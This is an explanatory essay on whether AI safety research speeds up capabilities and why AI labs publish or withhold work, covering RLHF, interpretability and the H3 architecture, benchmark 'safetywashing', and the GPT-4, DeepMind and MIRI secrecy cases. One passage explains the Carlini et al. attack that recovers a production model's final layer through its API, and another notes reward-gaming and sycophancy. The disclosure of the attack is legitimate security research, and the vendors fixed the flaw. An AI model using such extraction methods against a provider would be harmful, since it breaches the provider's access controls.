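Training also takes time. If a paper inspires somebody to start a doctorate in 2026, that person will qualify as a researcher in about 2031. Short programmes are faster, and *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that people often do useful work within a year. But one commenter guessed that perhaps half of the people who take up AI safety in the coming year will never catch up with the best AI systems at AI research. Another replied that newcomers would use the same systems to fill gaps in their knowledge, and so would not need five years of experience.

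If AI agents take over much of the research before today's students graduate, publishing will speed up progress less by training people and more by giving agents material to work with. Agents can already search public papers and code much faster than students can. But they can't find a rival's unpublished failures there, so developers will still want to hire the people who saw them.

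## Does published safety research also advance capabilities?

AI safety researchers have good reason to publish, because a safeguard protects nobody until developers learn about it and use it. But a method that makes a model better behaved may also make it more useful, and researchers who understand how networks work have a better chance of improving them. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) calls these side effects "capabilities externalities." Arguments about their size mostly concern two lines of research: training models on human preferences, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network.

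### Learning what people prefer

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and many goals are hard to express as one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the example of a robot learning to scramble an egg. A programmer who defines the reward in terms of the robot's sensors will probably leave something out, and the robot may earn the reward without making edible eggs. The researchers, from OpenAI and DeepMind, linked this problem to a wider concern that AI systems would pursue objectives their designers did not intend.

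Their solution, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), needs only people who can recognise good behaviour. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the system trains to earn a high predicted reward. If the reward model gives the clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

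P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) describes a way to learn rewards from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. The method assumes that a person is equally likely to choose either clip if their total rewards are equal, but has a 73 percent chance of choosing a clip whose reward is higher by 1 and a 95 percent chance if it is higher by 3. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Other researchers had been learning rewards from human ratings and rankings since at least 2011, and Christiano and colleagues described their main contribution as making the approach work for much more complex behaviour.

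OpenAI's alignment team later applied the method to GPT-3, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on a set of about 13,000.
2. Contractors ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings.
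3. The model answered about 31,000 prompts, and the PPO algorithm adjusted its weights to raise the reward model's scores.

Contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, over GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But InstructGPT initially did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The team called this loss an "alignment tax" and removed most of it by mixing ordinary pre-training into the last stage of training. So RLHF made GPT-3 far more useful to people giving it instructions while hardly changing its scores on academic tests.

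### How much did RLHF speed up AI?

OpenAI trained ChatGPT in nearly the same way as InstructGPT. Since ChatGPT set off a rush of investment, some people concluded that safety researchers had helped start a race. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work on RLHF, which he had helped lead at OpenAI.

He argued that researchers had to build the simple method before they could find out where it fails. More ambitious proposals, such as debate, use the same components. In debate, AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge a question too hard to judge alone. He also thought RLHF had added little commercial value by early 2023, because training a model to imitate good answers worked almost as well. He argued that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway once it became valuable, and that if safety researchers had kept models less useful, the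 world would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested more abruptly.

Christiano made what he called wild guesses about how much his work at OpenAI accelerated AI. He guessed that it put him among the hundred people who had accelerated AI most in those years, but not among the top ten. He also guessed that it sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent, and that powerful AI would arrive a few days sooner as a result. Those two estimates are consistent, since a 0.3% speedup over four years comes to a little over four days.

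Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on the post. He credited RLHF with most of ChatGPT's success and compared the product's effect to about $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He accepted $10 billion as plausible once Habryka explained that his figure for total AI investment was $200 billion to $500 billion a year. But Christiano thought the release had sped up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) by one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly towards that goal. Both estimates cover the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT, so the papers on RLHF can account for only part of it.

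The two men also disagreed about what a chatbot without RLHF would have been like. OpenAI had released one version of GPT-3.5 trained to imitate highly rated answers and a later one trained by reinforcement learning. Christiano considered the difference between them modest, but OpenAI may also have changed the training data. In May 2023, researchers at Meta provided better evidence for his view. They fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning, and people rated its answers at least as good as those of OpenAI's RLHF version 65 percent of the time. This comparison is also imperfect, because Meta started from a newer base model.

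It is harder to tell whether somebody else would soon have built an RLHF chatbot. DeepMind described one, Sparrow, in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, so OpenAI was not the only company using the method. But Sparrow is weak evidence that others would have developed the method independently, because Geoffrey Irving, a senior member of the Sparrow team, had started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models before he moved to DeepMind. Habryka had said he would be more convinced by a team with no such connection to Christiano's group.

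### Safety methods in later models

The debate in early 2023 was about chatbots, but RLHF may have mattered more for the reasoning models that came later. GRPO, the algorithm used to train DeepSeek's R1, modifies PPO, and the DeepSeek paper that introduced GRPO cites Ouyang and colleagues for the penalty that keeps a model close to a reference copy. Developers who had built software and teams for RLHF could reuse both when they began rewarding models for correct answers in mathematics. They could have developed reasoning models without RLHF, though more slowly. OpenAI had published PPO in 2017 for games and simulated robots, and researchers had used reinforcement learning to improve machine translation before anyone applied RLHF to large language models.

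Developers have also adopted constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in December 2022. A model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles, and an AI system then does much of the comparing of answers that people do in RLHF. In its technical report on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek said it had used this approach for questions without a checkable answer, and that the approach had significantly improved the model's results on subjective evaluations. This is unusually direct evidence that a published safety method helped a competitor build a better model. Anthropic still uses later versions of the method. When it published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to generate training data.

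Other safety methods seem to advance capabilities less. OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches a reasoning model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. OpenAI used this method in its o-series models and in the open-weight models it released in August 2025. It reported that the method made models harder to trick into giving harmful answers and less likely to refuse harmless requests. Fewer needless refusals make a product more attractive, but there is little reason to expect such training to improve a model's mathematics or programming.

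### Induction heads and Hungry Hungry Hippos

In 2022 an interpretability team at Anthropic studied induction heads, which are attention heads that help a transformer continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. An attention head is one of several attention calculations that run in parallel in each layer. Suppose a text has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" and has now reached "Mrs" again. A head in an earlier layer has copied information about each word to the position of the next word, so the position of "Dalloway" also carries the information that "Mrs" came before it. In a later layer, the induction head uses this information to locate "Dalloway" and makes that word more likely to come next. This works even if the two words never appeared together in training.

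Anthropic's researchers found that induction heads form during a short phase early in training, just as the model becomes much better at using earlier parts of a text. Experiments showed that the heads caused much of this improvement in small models, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

In December 2022, Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used this work to design H3 ("Hungry Hungry Hippos"), an alternative to attention. H3 is a state-space model. Like a recurrent network, it keeps a running summary of the text, but it updates that summary by a linear rule, so a chip can process a whole training text in parallel. For a text of n tokens, the computation needed for attention grows with n², while for H3 it grows with n × log n. At 100,000 tokens, n² is about 6,000 times as large as n × log n, but the practical gain is much smaller because the operations differ.

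Existing state-space models were worse than transformers at language, and Fu and colleagues used small artificial tasks to find out why. In one task, a model had to continue a repeated pattern, as induction heads do. In another, called associative recall, it had to read a list of pairs and return the partner of a given item. They sketched how a two-layer attention model could solve the second task, and *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a 2023 forum post, quotes them as saying that Anthropic's paper inspired the sketch. Earlier state-space models did poorly on these tasks because they struggled to remember and compare particular tokens. Their model, H3, has one component that remembers recent tokens and another that stores information for longer, and it multiplies their outputs to compare tokens. With 125 million parameters, H3 predicted text almost as well as a transformer, and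 a version that kept two attention layers did better than the transformer.

The post's writer doubted that this kind of architecture would become the state of the art. By 2026 it had done better than the writer expected, though mainly in combination with attention. Dao and Albert Gu simplified H3's design in Mamba, which they published in December 2023 and tested on an induction-head task. IBM's Granite 4.0 models have nine Mamba layers for every attention layer, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 also combines the two. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses a related method in three-quarters of its layers. Leading closed developers may use similar designs without disclosing it.

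A researcher replying to the case study said that, as far as he knew, no capability gain credited to interpretability had lasted as models grew. The hybrid models weaken that argument, but their existence doesn't show that Anthropic's paper led to them. Gu, Dao and others had been working on state-space models since 2020, and DeepMind researchers had used associative recall as a test in 2014. Anthropic's researchers gave those working on state-space models a clearer account of what attention could do that their models could not. That probably saved some time, but much less than the architecture's whole history would suggest.

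### Should interpretability researchers publish?

H3 worried some safety researchers, and in April 2023 Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan published an essay that asked whether researchers should keep interpretability findings private. They thought that a better understanding of networks would help with safety and capabilities, probably to a similar extent. Few past gains in capabilities had come from interpretability, since developers had made most of their progress through broad insights and trial and error. But this might only mean that interpretability was not yet advanced enough to be useful for anything.

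Hobbhahn and Chan also expected a small number of publications to have most of the effect, which makes past experience a poor guide to the risk. If one paper in a hundred were seriously harmful, a researcher would still have a 95 percent chance of publishing five papers without incident. They therefore proposed differential publishing, in which authors choose the audience for each result by weighing its benefit to safety against its potential benefit to capabilities. Authors would publish low-risk work widely and first show high-risk work to a few trusted people and organisations. However, they may misjudge the risk. Anthropic's paper on induction heads explained an existing architecture, and it was not obvious in advance that this would be useful for designing a new one.

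Nate Soares had made a stronger case for secrecy in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which already kept most of its research private. He did not think interpretability research was close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and he accepted that secrecy would hinder the growth the field needed. But he expected researchers to come across serious capability improvements before they understood enough to make AI safe. He wanted researchers from different organisations to form a closed network, share findings freely within it and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He added that keeping direct capabilities research private was much more urgent.

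Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, doubted that anyone could separate safety insights from capabilities insights. He thought that making AI safe would require understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training it, and that anyone who could do that would probably also know how to build much better models. He compared neural-network theory to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for reactors and bombs. If he is right, differential publishing works only for results too shallow to matter much for safety.

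Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, thought publishing almost all interpretability research was clearly good. He suspected that objections to it came more from a rule against contributing to capabilities than from an estimate of the harm. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, agreed that some results, such as induction heads, could do direct harm, but he thought a large, open field was worth that risk. He argued that researchers influence the outcome more by choosing what to study than by deciding whether to publish, and that someone whose result would be harmful to publish should usually have worked on something else. He also thought newcomers worried far too much, since a first project is unlikely to produce a real advance in capabilities.

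Secrecy would do more harm if interpretability depends on widely used tools. A reply to Soares's post compared such tools to PyTorch, which improved because thousands of users reported problems and made small changes. The commenter would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everybody could then easily look inside their models. Researchers in a closed network could still share insights, but far fewer people would test their software.

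Several people in the debate also argued that any general insight would help capabilities researchers more than safety researchers, because capabilities researchers are far more numerous and have an easier problem. Someone replying to the case study pointed out that this doesn't follow, because one more way to improve capabilities may add little if there are already many, while one workable way to make AI safe could be extremely valuable if there are hardly any.

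Later results have given both sides less reason to worry than they expected. In March 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it would put less effort into sparse autoencoders, then the most popular tool for finding concepts inside a model, after a much simpler method did better at detecting harmful requests. Researchers are still very far from being able to write a language model by hand, so the situation Soares and Bushnaq feared has not yet arisen.

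### Measuring the side effects

Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed that researchers measure capability externalities instead of arguing about them. Anyone who develops a safety method would test how much it improves a measure of safety and how much it improves general capabilities, such as the accuracy of an image classifier. Suppose that among ordinary classifiers, each extra point of accuracy comes with half a point of improvement in detecting unusual images. A method that adds four points of accuracy and two points of detection has then improved detection only as much as a better classifier would, while a method that adds two points of detection without changing accuracy has improved the balance between safety and capabilities.

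Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, turned the question towards the tests themselves. They asked which safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. If a benchmark does, a developer can train a larger model, get a higher score and present it as progress in safety. The procedure has three steps:

1. Collect models' scores on ordinary capability benchmarks and put them all on the same scale. The main analysis used 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
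2. Find the weighted sum of these scores that varies most between models, using a technique called principal component analysis, and treat it as each model's capability score. This single number captured about 71 percent of the variation. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, for example, and the much weaker Llama-2 7B scored −1.86.
3. Rank the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculate the correlation between the rankings. If the orders are identical, the correlation is 100 percent, and if one is the reverse of the other, it is −100 percent.

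Ren and colleagues scored every safety benchmark so that a higher number meant a safer model:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people would prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 78% |
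| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 29% |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated attacks | −28% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 82 percent. GPQA's creators hoped it would help researchers study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, but it ranks models much as an ordinary capability test does. In the last two rows, more capable models were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear and knew more about biological weapons, so a more capable model isn't automatically a safer one.

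The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of subject. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70 percent of the time when it states 70 percent confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards accuracy. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time has a Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better. A model that is always 90 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time scores 0.09 because it is more accurate, though both are perfectly calibrated. Among chat models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a 96 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20 percent for a metric that measures only calibration error.

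A high correlation doesn't show that safety research on the topic advanced capabilities. More training computation can raise both scores, so they may rise together even if no safety method affects either. MT-Bench has one of the highest correlations in the table, and RLHF improves the kind of answers it measures, yet RLHF initially lowered GPT-3's scores on several academic tests. To find out how a method affects capabilities, researchers have to train the same model with and without it, as Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed.

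A low correlation doesn't show that a paper is safe to publish either. With only 26 models, a correlation between about −39 and 39 percent could easily arise by chance, and many of the models are closely related, which makes the estimates even less reliable. Ren and colleagues also left out interpretability, which has no well-established benchmarks. A benchmark score would not have shown that a paper on induction heads might help people design state-space models.

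Even a well-controlled experiment can show only whether a method improves a model, not how much time publishing the method saved. Tests of academic ability also miss the demand pathway. If OpenAI had measured InstructGPT's capability externalities in 2022 with standard reading and translation tests, it would have found almost none, eight months before it launched ChatGPT, which it trained with the same method.

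## Why do developers publish or withhold, and what has withholding done?

In March 2022 OpenAI explained how it had trained InstructGPT in enough detail for rivals to copy the method. A year later it launched GPT-4 with a long report that left out nearly everything about the training. Companies have several reasons to publish research, but some of these weakened once the research led to products that rivals wanted to match.

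### Why companies give research away

Researchers build their careers on papers, so an employer that forbids publishing has to offer them something else. For *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern asked biologists finishing their postdoctoral training about their job offers. Better scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, so he compared offers made to the same person. The offers that allowed publishing paid less, which suggests that scientists will give up some salary to publish. Apple did not let its AI researchers publish until December 2016, and its secrecy had reportedly made them hard to hire for years.

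OpenAI's founders discussed this motive privately. In January 2016, a month after OpenAI launched, Ilya Sutskever wrote to his co-founders that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped recruitment. Later, he thought, "it's totally OK to not share the science." OpenAI released the email in 2024 during a dispute with one of those co-founders, Elon Musk. The email is better evidence than a public statement because Sutskever wasn't writing for the public.

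A detailed paper also lets experts check a company's claims. This matters less when people can try the model themselves. OpenAI launched ChatGPT without a paper, and millions of users soon knew what it could do.

Some companies earn their money from something other than the research. NVIDIA's free software encourages people to buy its chips. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, and in July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that releasing the Llama models didn't undercut Meta because its business wasn't selling access to models. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

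Publishing also helps a company maintain its absorptive capacity, which is its ability to understand and use other people's research. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 that companies do research partly to have this ability. Researchers who present their work at conferences get comments on it and hear about unpublished results.

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, gave several of these reasons in a July 2024 interview. He said that secrecy gives a company only a brief lead when technology is changing quickly, that a company's lasting advantage is its team, and that publishing earns the respect that attracts good people.

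### Why they stop

The clearest reason to stop publishing is that competitors read the papers. The Washington Post reported that in February 2023 Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told his staff the company would publish AI research only after turning it into products. He said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading Google's papers.

Fear of misuse is another reason. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier in 2022 that ethical concerns were the main reason Google had not released its chatbot model LaMDA, and that her managers were genuinely worried. The worries may have been sincere, but they did not hold Google back for long once a competitor succeeded. Google announced Bard, which ran on LaMDA, about ten weeks after ChatGPT came out.

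Cottier also suggests that companies may keep quiet to avoid regulation, since publicity about what models can do attracts officials' attention. Companies have good reason not to admit this, so there is little evidence either way. Lawsuits are a more visible threat, and a developer that describes its training data in detail makes copyright cases easier to bring. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over books it had used.

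Outsiders often can't tell which motive matters most, because withholding research can protect both the public and the company's profits. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and charities, warns that a company could adopt an overly strict policy to protect its intellectual property and present the policy as social responsibility.

### What OpenAI left out about GPT-4

OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons for leaving the details out of the GPT-4 report. Sutskever told The Verge at the time that competition was the more important reason, though he expected safety to become more important later. Compared with the reports on GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V3, the omissions are striking:

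| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | Withheld | 671 billion, of which 37 billion run for each token |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | Withheld | 14.8 trillion |
| Learning rate and batch size | Published | Withheld | Published |
| Computation | 3.1 × 10²³ operations | Withheld | 2.8 million chip-hours |
| Weights | Withheld | Withheld | Released |

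Keeping GPT-4's design secret doesn't seem to have held back OpenAI's largest rival for long. In December 2023, nine months after GPT-4's launch, Google announced Gemini Ultra, which it said beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Google's DeepMind had taken seven months to produce a better model than GPT-3, whose design OpenAI had described in full. The two-month difference is small, and cost could explain it, because GPT-4 was several times as expensive to train as GPT-3. Some of the secrets also leaked. In July 2023 SemiAnalysis published what it said was GPT-4's design, a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.8 trillion parameters, though OpenAI has never confirmed this.

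Academics lost more, because they could test GPT-4's answers but couldn't study how its size or training data affected them. OpenAI's reputation also suffered, and when Musk sued the company in 2024, he cited GPT-4's secret design as evidence that it had abandoned its founding mission. OpenAI could still hire well because it now had money, chips and a famous product to offer.

### Google DeepMind's embargo

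In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. The report, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), drew on interviews with seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper deserved publication. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to share ideas that competitors could exploit, or results that made its Gemini models look worse than others.

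Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A person close to DeepMind disputed part of this, telling the Financial Times that DeepMind does publish security flaws after giving the affected company time to fix them. DeepMind said it remained committed to research while balancing it with commercial interests, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

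A six-month embargo delays only other developers, because DeepMind can use its own methods immediately. In the earlier example, a method that cut computation by a factor of 1.2 was worth about 0.8 months, so rivals would be at most that much further behind during the embargo and could catch up soon afterwards. They would fall behind by less if they found the method themselves before it was published, as several did with reasoning models.

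The chief executive of the start-up Iris.ai made the stronger claim that the restrictions would stifle innovation (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). That could be true if DeepMind withheld a method as important as the Transformer, and one DeepMind researcher said they couldn't imagine the company publishing the Transformer paper now. But nobody outside DeepMind knows which papers it has delayed, so outsiders can't add up the effect.

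Withholding research also hurts DeepMind's researchers. A rival can publish first and take the credit, and a researcher with no recent papers has a harder time getting hired. One former employee told the newspaper that being unable to publish is a career killer. Márquez quotes another former researcher as saying the company now cares more about products than about publishing results "for the general public good."

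### How far has disclosure fallen?

In 2022 Cottier was 70 percent confident that the three leading language model developers would be more closed in every following year than they were then. The broadest measure of what companies disclose is a yearly index from researchers at Stanford and other universities, which gives a company one point for each of 100 pieces of information it makes public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025.

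Both changes reflect how the index was compiled as well as how companies behaved. In 2024 the researchers started asking companies to submit reports, and companies revealed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 items. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that in 2025 the researchers changed the items for the first time and made the standard stricter. They also added companies that scored low, such as xAI, with 14 points.

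Still, some companies clearly became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation and energy it had used to train its model in 2024, but not in 2025. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29 and OpenAI's by 14, and the new items alone probably don't explain drops that large.

The index is a poor measure of how much a company helps its competitors. Only three of the 100 items are specifically about training methods, and others cover topics such as water use and whistleblower protection. IBM scored 95, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30 even though all three had released the weights of their main models. Other developers have probably learned far more from DeepSeek's papers than from IBM's disclosures.

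Training code is closer to what a competitor needs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code and only four with open-source code. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, training data size or training time for several of their largest models.

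Many AI companies have published little research. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* describes a July 2026 preprint, not yet peer reviewed, by John Ioannidis and colleagues at Stanford. They studied 317 AI "unicorns", start-ups valued at more than $1 billion, and found that 166 had never led a research paper. Sixteen companies accounted for 92 percent of the citations, and OpenAI alone for 39 percent.

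The preprint doesn't show a decline, because it counts each company's papers over its whole history. Many of these companies build products on other people's models and may have had nothing to publish. The correlation between a company's value and its number of papers was close to zero (0.017), so start-ups don't seem to need papers to attract investors. They keep ties to academic research, since 38 percent of the company researchers who wrote papers also held posts at universities or research institutes.

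### Do Chinese developers still publish?

Chinese developers have continued to describe their methods in detail. Several of their 2026 technical reports disclose the use of the Muon optimizer, for example, and few leading American companies would now reveal even that much about their best models.

But Chinese developers don't publish everything. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model in 2025, and DeepSeek has never released its training data. If these companies take the lead, or earn most of their revenue from selling access to their models, they will have the same reasons to stop publishing that OpenAI and Google had. Liang argued for openness when DeepSeek was still trying to catch up and had few customers to lose.

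### Control over outside evaluators

Developers also want a say in what outsiders publish about them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive promised that evaluators working inside the company could publish their main findings without Anthropic editing them, and OpenAI soon made a similar promise. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that until at least 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals.

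Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, though it keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI usually removes secret details from reports, but said it does not want to approve whole reports. Evaluators may say when OpenAI has made large cuts.

The companies' fear is reasonable, because somebody who watches a training run can learn what failed as well as what worked. But readers seldom need to know how a developer trained a model to understand a finding that it is dangerous. By removing only the training details, a company can tell the public much more than if it controlled the whole report, without telling its rivals any more.

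### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a version with 124 million. It worried that people would use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, and looked for signs of misuse between releases.

OpenAI had described the method in a paper, so well-equipped groups could replicate GPT-2 without waiting for OpenAI to release it. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who had also replicated the model, planned to release his version but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. He decided that ignoring OpenAI's caution would make it harder for anyone to be cautious about a more dangerous model later. His version also turned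 out to be much weaker than the original. Leahy later helped found EleutherAI.

The two Brown University students who had used Google's free chips released their own full-size version on 22 August, arguing that anyone with enough money could do the same. The staged release therefore delayed a full-size model by about six months for people who couldn't train one. It did not noticeably slow the leading developers. NVIDIA had trained the much larger Megatron by August, and OpenAI could keep working towards GPT-3.

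In November OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean that the delay was unnecessary or that few people wanted to misuse a model of that quality. The delay gave researchers time to test how well people and software could recognise GPT-2's writing. Many critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention. Whatever OpenAI intended, newspapers around the world covered an AI that was supposedly too dangerous to release, and this may have made more people want to build one. Announcing a capability while withholding the model can therefore increase interest in building it, even as it slows the spread of tools.

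### Structured access

With GPT-3, OpenAI moved to structured access, which lets people use a model through a controlled interface without giving them the weights. OpenAI admitted selected testers in June 2020 and dropped the waiting list in November 2021. It could set rules for users and cut off anyone who broke them, which is impossible once people have downloaded the weights.

Researchers who needed the weights of a model as large as GPT-3 had to wait almost two years, until Meta released OPT-175B. Developers who wanted to build a rival could start almost immediately, because the GPT-3 paper described the design. Structured access also brought OpenAI revenue. The company therefore gave up little by choosing it, so we can't tell from that choice how much OpenAI worried about misuse.

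An interface can also reveal facts about the model behind it. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two of OpenAI's smaller models for less than $20. At its last step, a language model calculates

s = W × h

where h is a list of d numbers that summarises the text so far, W is a fixed grid of weights, and s is a list with a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while d may be only a few thousand. Each s is a weighted sum of the same d columns of W. However many lists of scores somebody collects, no more than d of them can be independent, in the sense that none is a combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues collected more than d lists and counted the independent ones, which gave them d, the width of the network. They then used the same lists to work out W itself,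 except for an unknown choice of coordinates.

OpenAI's interface showed only the highest token scores, but the researchers could reconstruct the rest because users could raise any token's score. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. The attack didn't recover the other layers, which do most of the model's computation, so it would have helped a rival very little and is a less serious leak than distillation.

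### MIRI's secrecy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had no product to protect, so it is a clearer case of withholding because of risk. In November 2018 Nate Soares announced that most of its results would stay private unless staff explicitly decided to publish them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about how intelligent systems work, and Soares thought the answers might also help people build more powerful ones. He also hoped researchers would think more freely if they didn't have to ask whether each new idea was safe to share.

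In December 2020 Soares wrote that this research had largely failed. Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. The secrecy therefore probably did little to delay AI capabilities, although research that fails to make AI safe can still contain an idea that would make AI more powerful. Outsiders can't check whether this research contains one, because MIRI has not published most of it.

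The policy did have drawbacks. Donors had to support research they couldn't judge, and MIRI's researchers had few papers to show other employers. Other safety researchers couldn't learn in detail why the approach had failed, so they may repeat some of it. MIRI could have prevented this by publishing what it had tried and why it failed, but if it was right about the risk, even that might have helped capabilities researchers.

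### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

In 2021 the Partnership on AI tried to set norms for the whole field with six recommendations for responsible publication. It said researchers should report more about their work and make it normal to discuss its possible consequences. Leaders of research organisations should review those consequences early and praise staff who point out harmful ones. Conferences and journals should consider the consequences in peer review and set up a separate process for judging risky papers.

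None of the six tells authors to withhold their work, and the Partnership thinks that publishing as openly as possible is usually the responsible choice. For the exceptions, it describes several ways to wait. An author can release a result in stages, announce a release date in advance, or delay until safeguards are ready. In an "evented" release, the author waits for a specific event, such as another group coming close to publishing similar work. The author loses some of the credit this way and can't delay the result past the point when someone else rediscovers it.

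The Partnership compares AI with computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the company that made it before telling the public, so that the company can fix it. A method for making convincing fake videos exploits a weakness in human eyesight, so there is no company to tell that could fix it. Delaying publication is most useful when someone can prepare a defence in the meantime.

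Authors who hold back work on their own may gain little, because a competitor can use the time to launch a similar system without safeguards, and a conference that requires data may reject a paper whose authors keep theirs private. The Partnership therefore wants organisations to coordinate, but its recommendations are voluntary. In 2020, NeurIPS had already begun requiring authors to include a statement on the wider effects of their work, and a year later it replaced the statement with a checklist. The checklist takes little time to fill in, and there is no sign that it has delayed many papers.

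### Did progress slow down?

Models kept improving quickly as the leading developers disclosed less. In November 2023, when researchers released GPQA, the test of graduate-level science questions, a system based on GPT-4 answered 39 percent correctly. Two years later Google reported 92 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, whose size and training data it has not disclosed. Wan and colleagues also mention that models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

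But progress might have been faster with more openness, and growth in computing could have hidden the difference. Stanford HAI reports that the world's computing capacity for AI has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Suppose that computation used to triple each year while better methods made it five times as productive, so that effective compute grew 15-fold a year. If secrecy then cut the yearly gain from methods to threefold, but investors paid for computation to grow fivefold, effective compute would still grow 15-fold. The models' scores would show no slowdown, even though methods were improving much more slowly.

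A simple comparison of progress before and after companies stopped publishing is also misleading, because rapid progress helped cause the secrecy. Companies stopped publishing partly because AI had become valuable, and the same commercial success paid for more chips and researchers. Secrecy and rapid progress would therefore have appeared together even if secrecy slowed each developer down.

The leading companies also lost very little access to other people's research when they stopped sharing their own. Researchers published more than 900,000 AI papers in 2025, by the count in Ioannidis's preprint, and anyone at OpenAI or Google could read DeepSeek's reports. American biochemists lost far more access during the First World War. The years since 2023 show what happens when a few leaders publish less while most others carry on, but give little idea of what would happen if everyone stopped.

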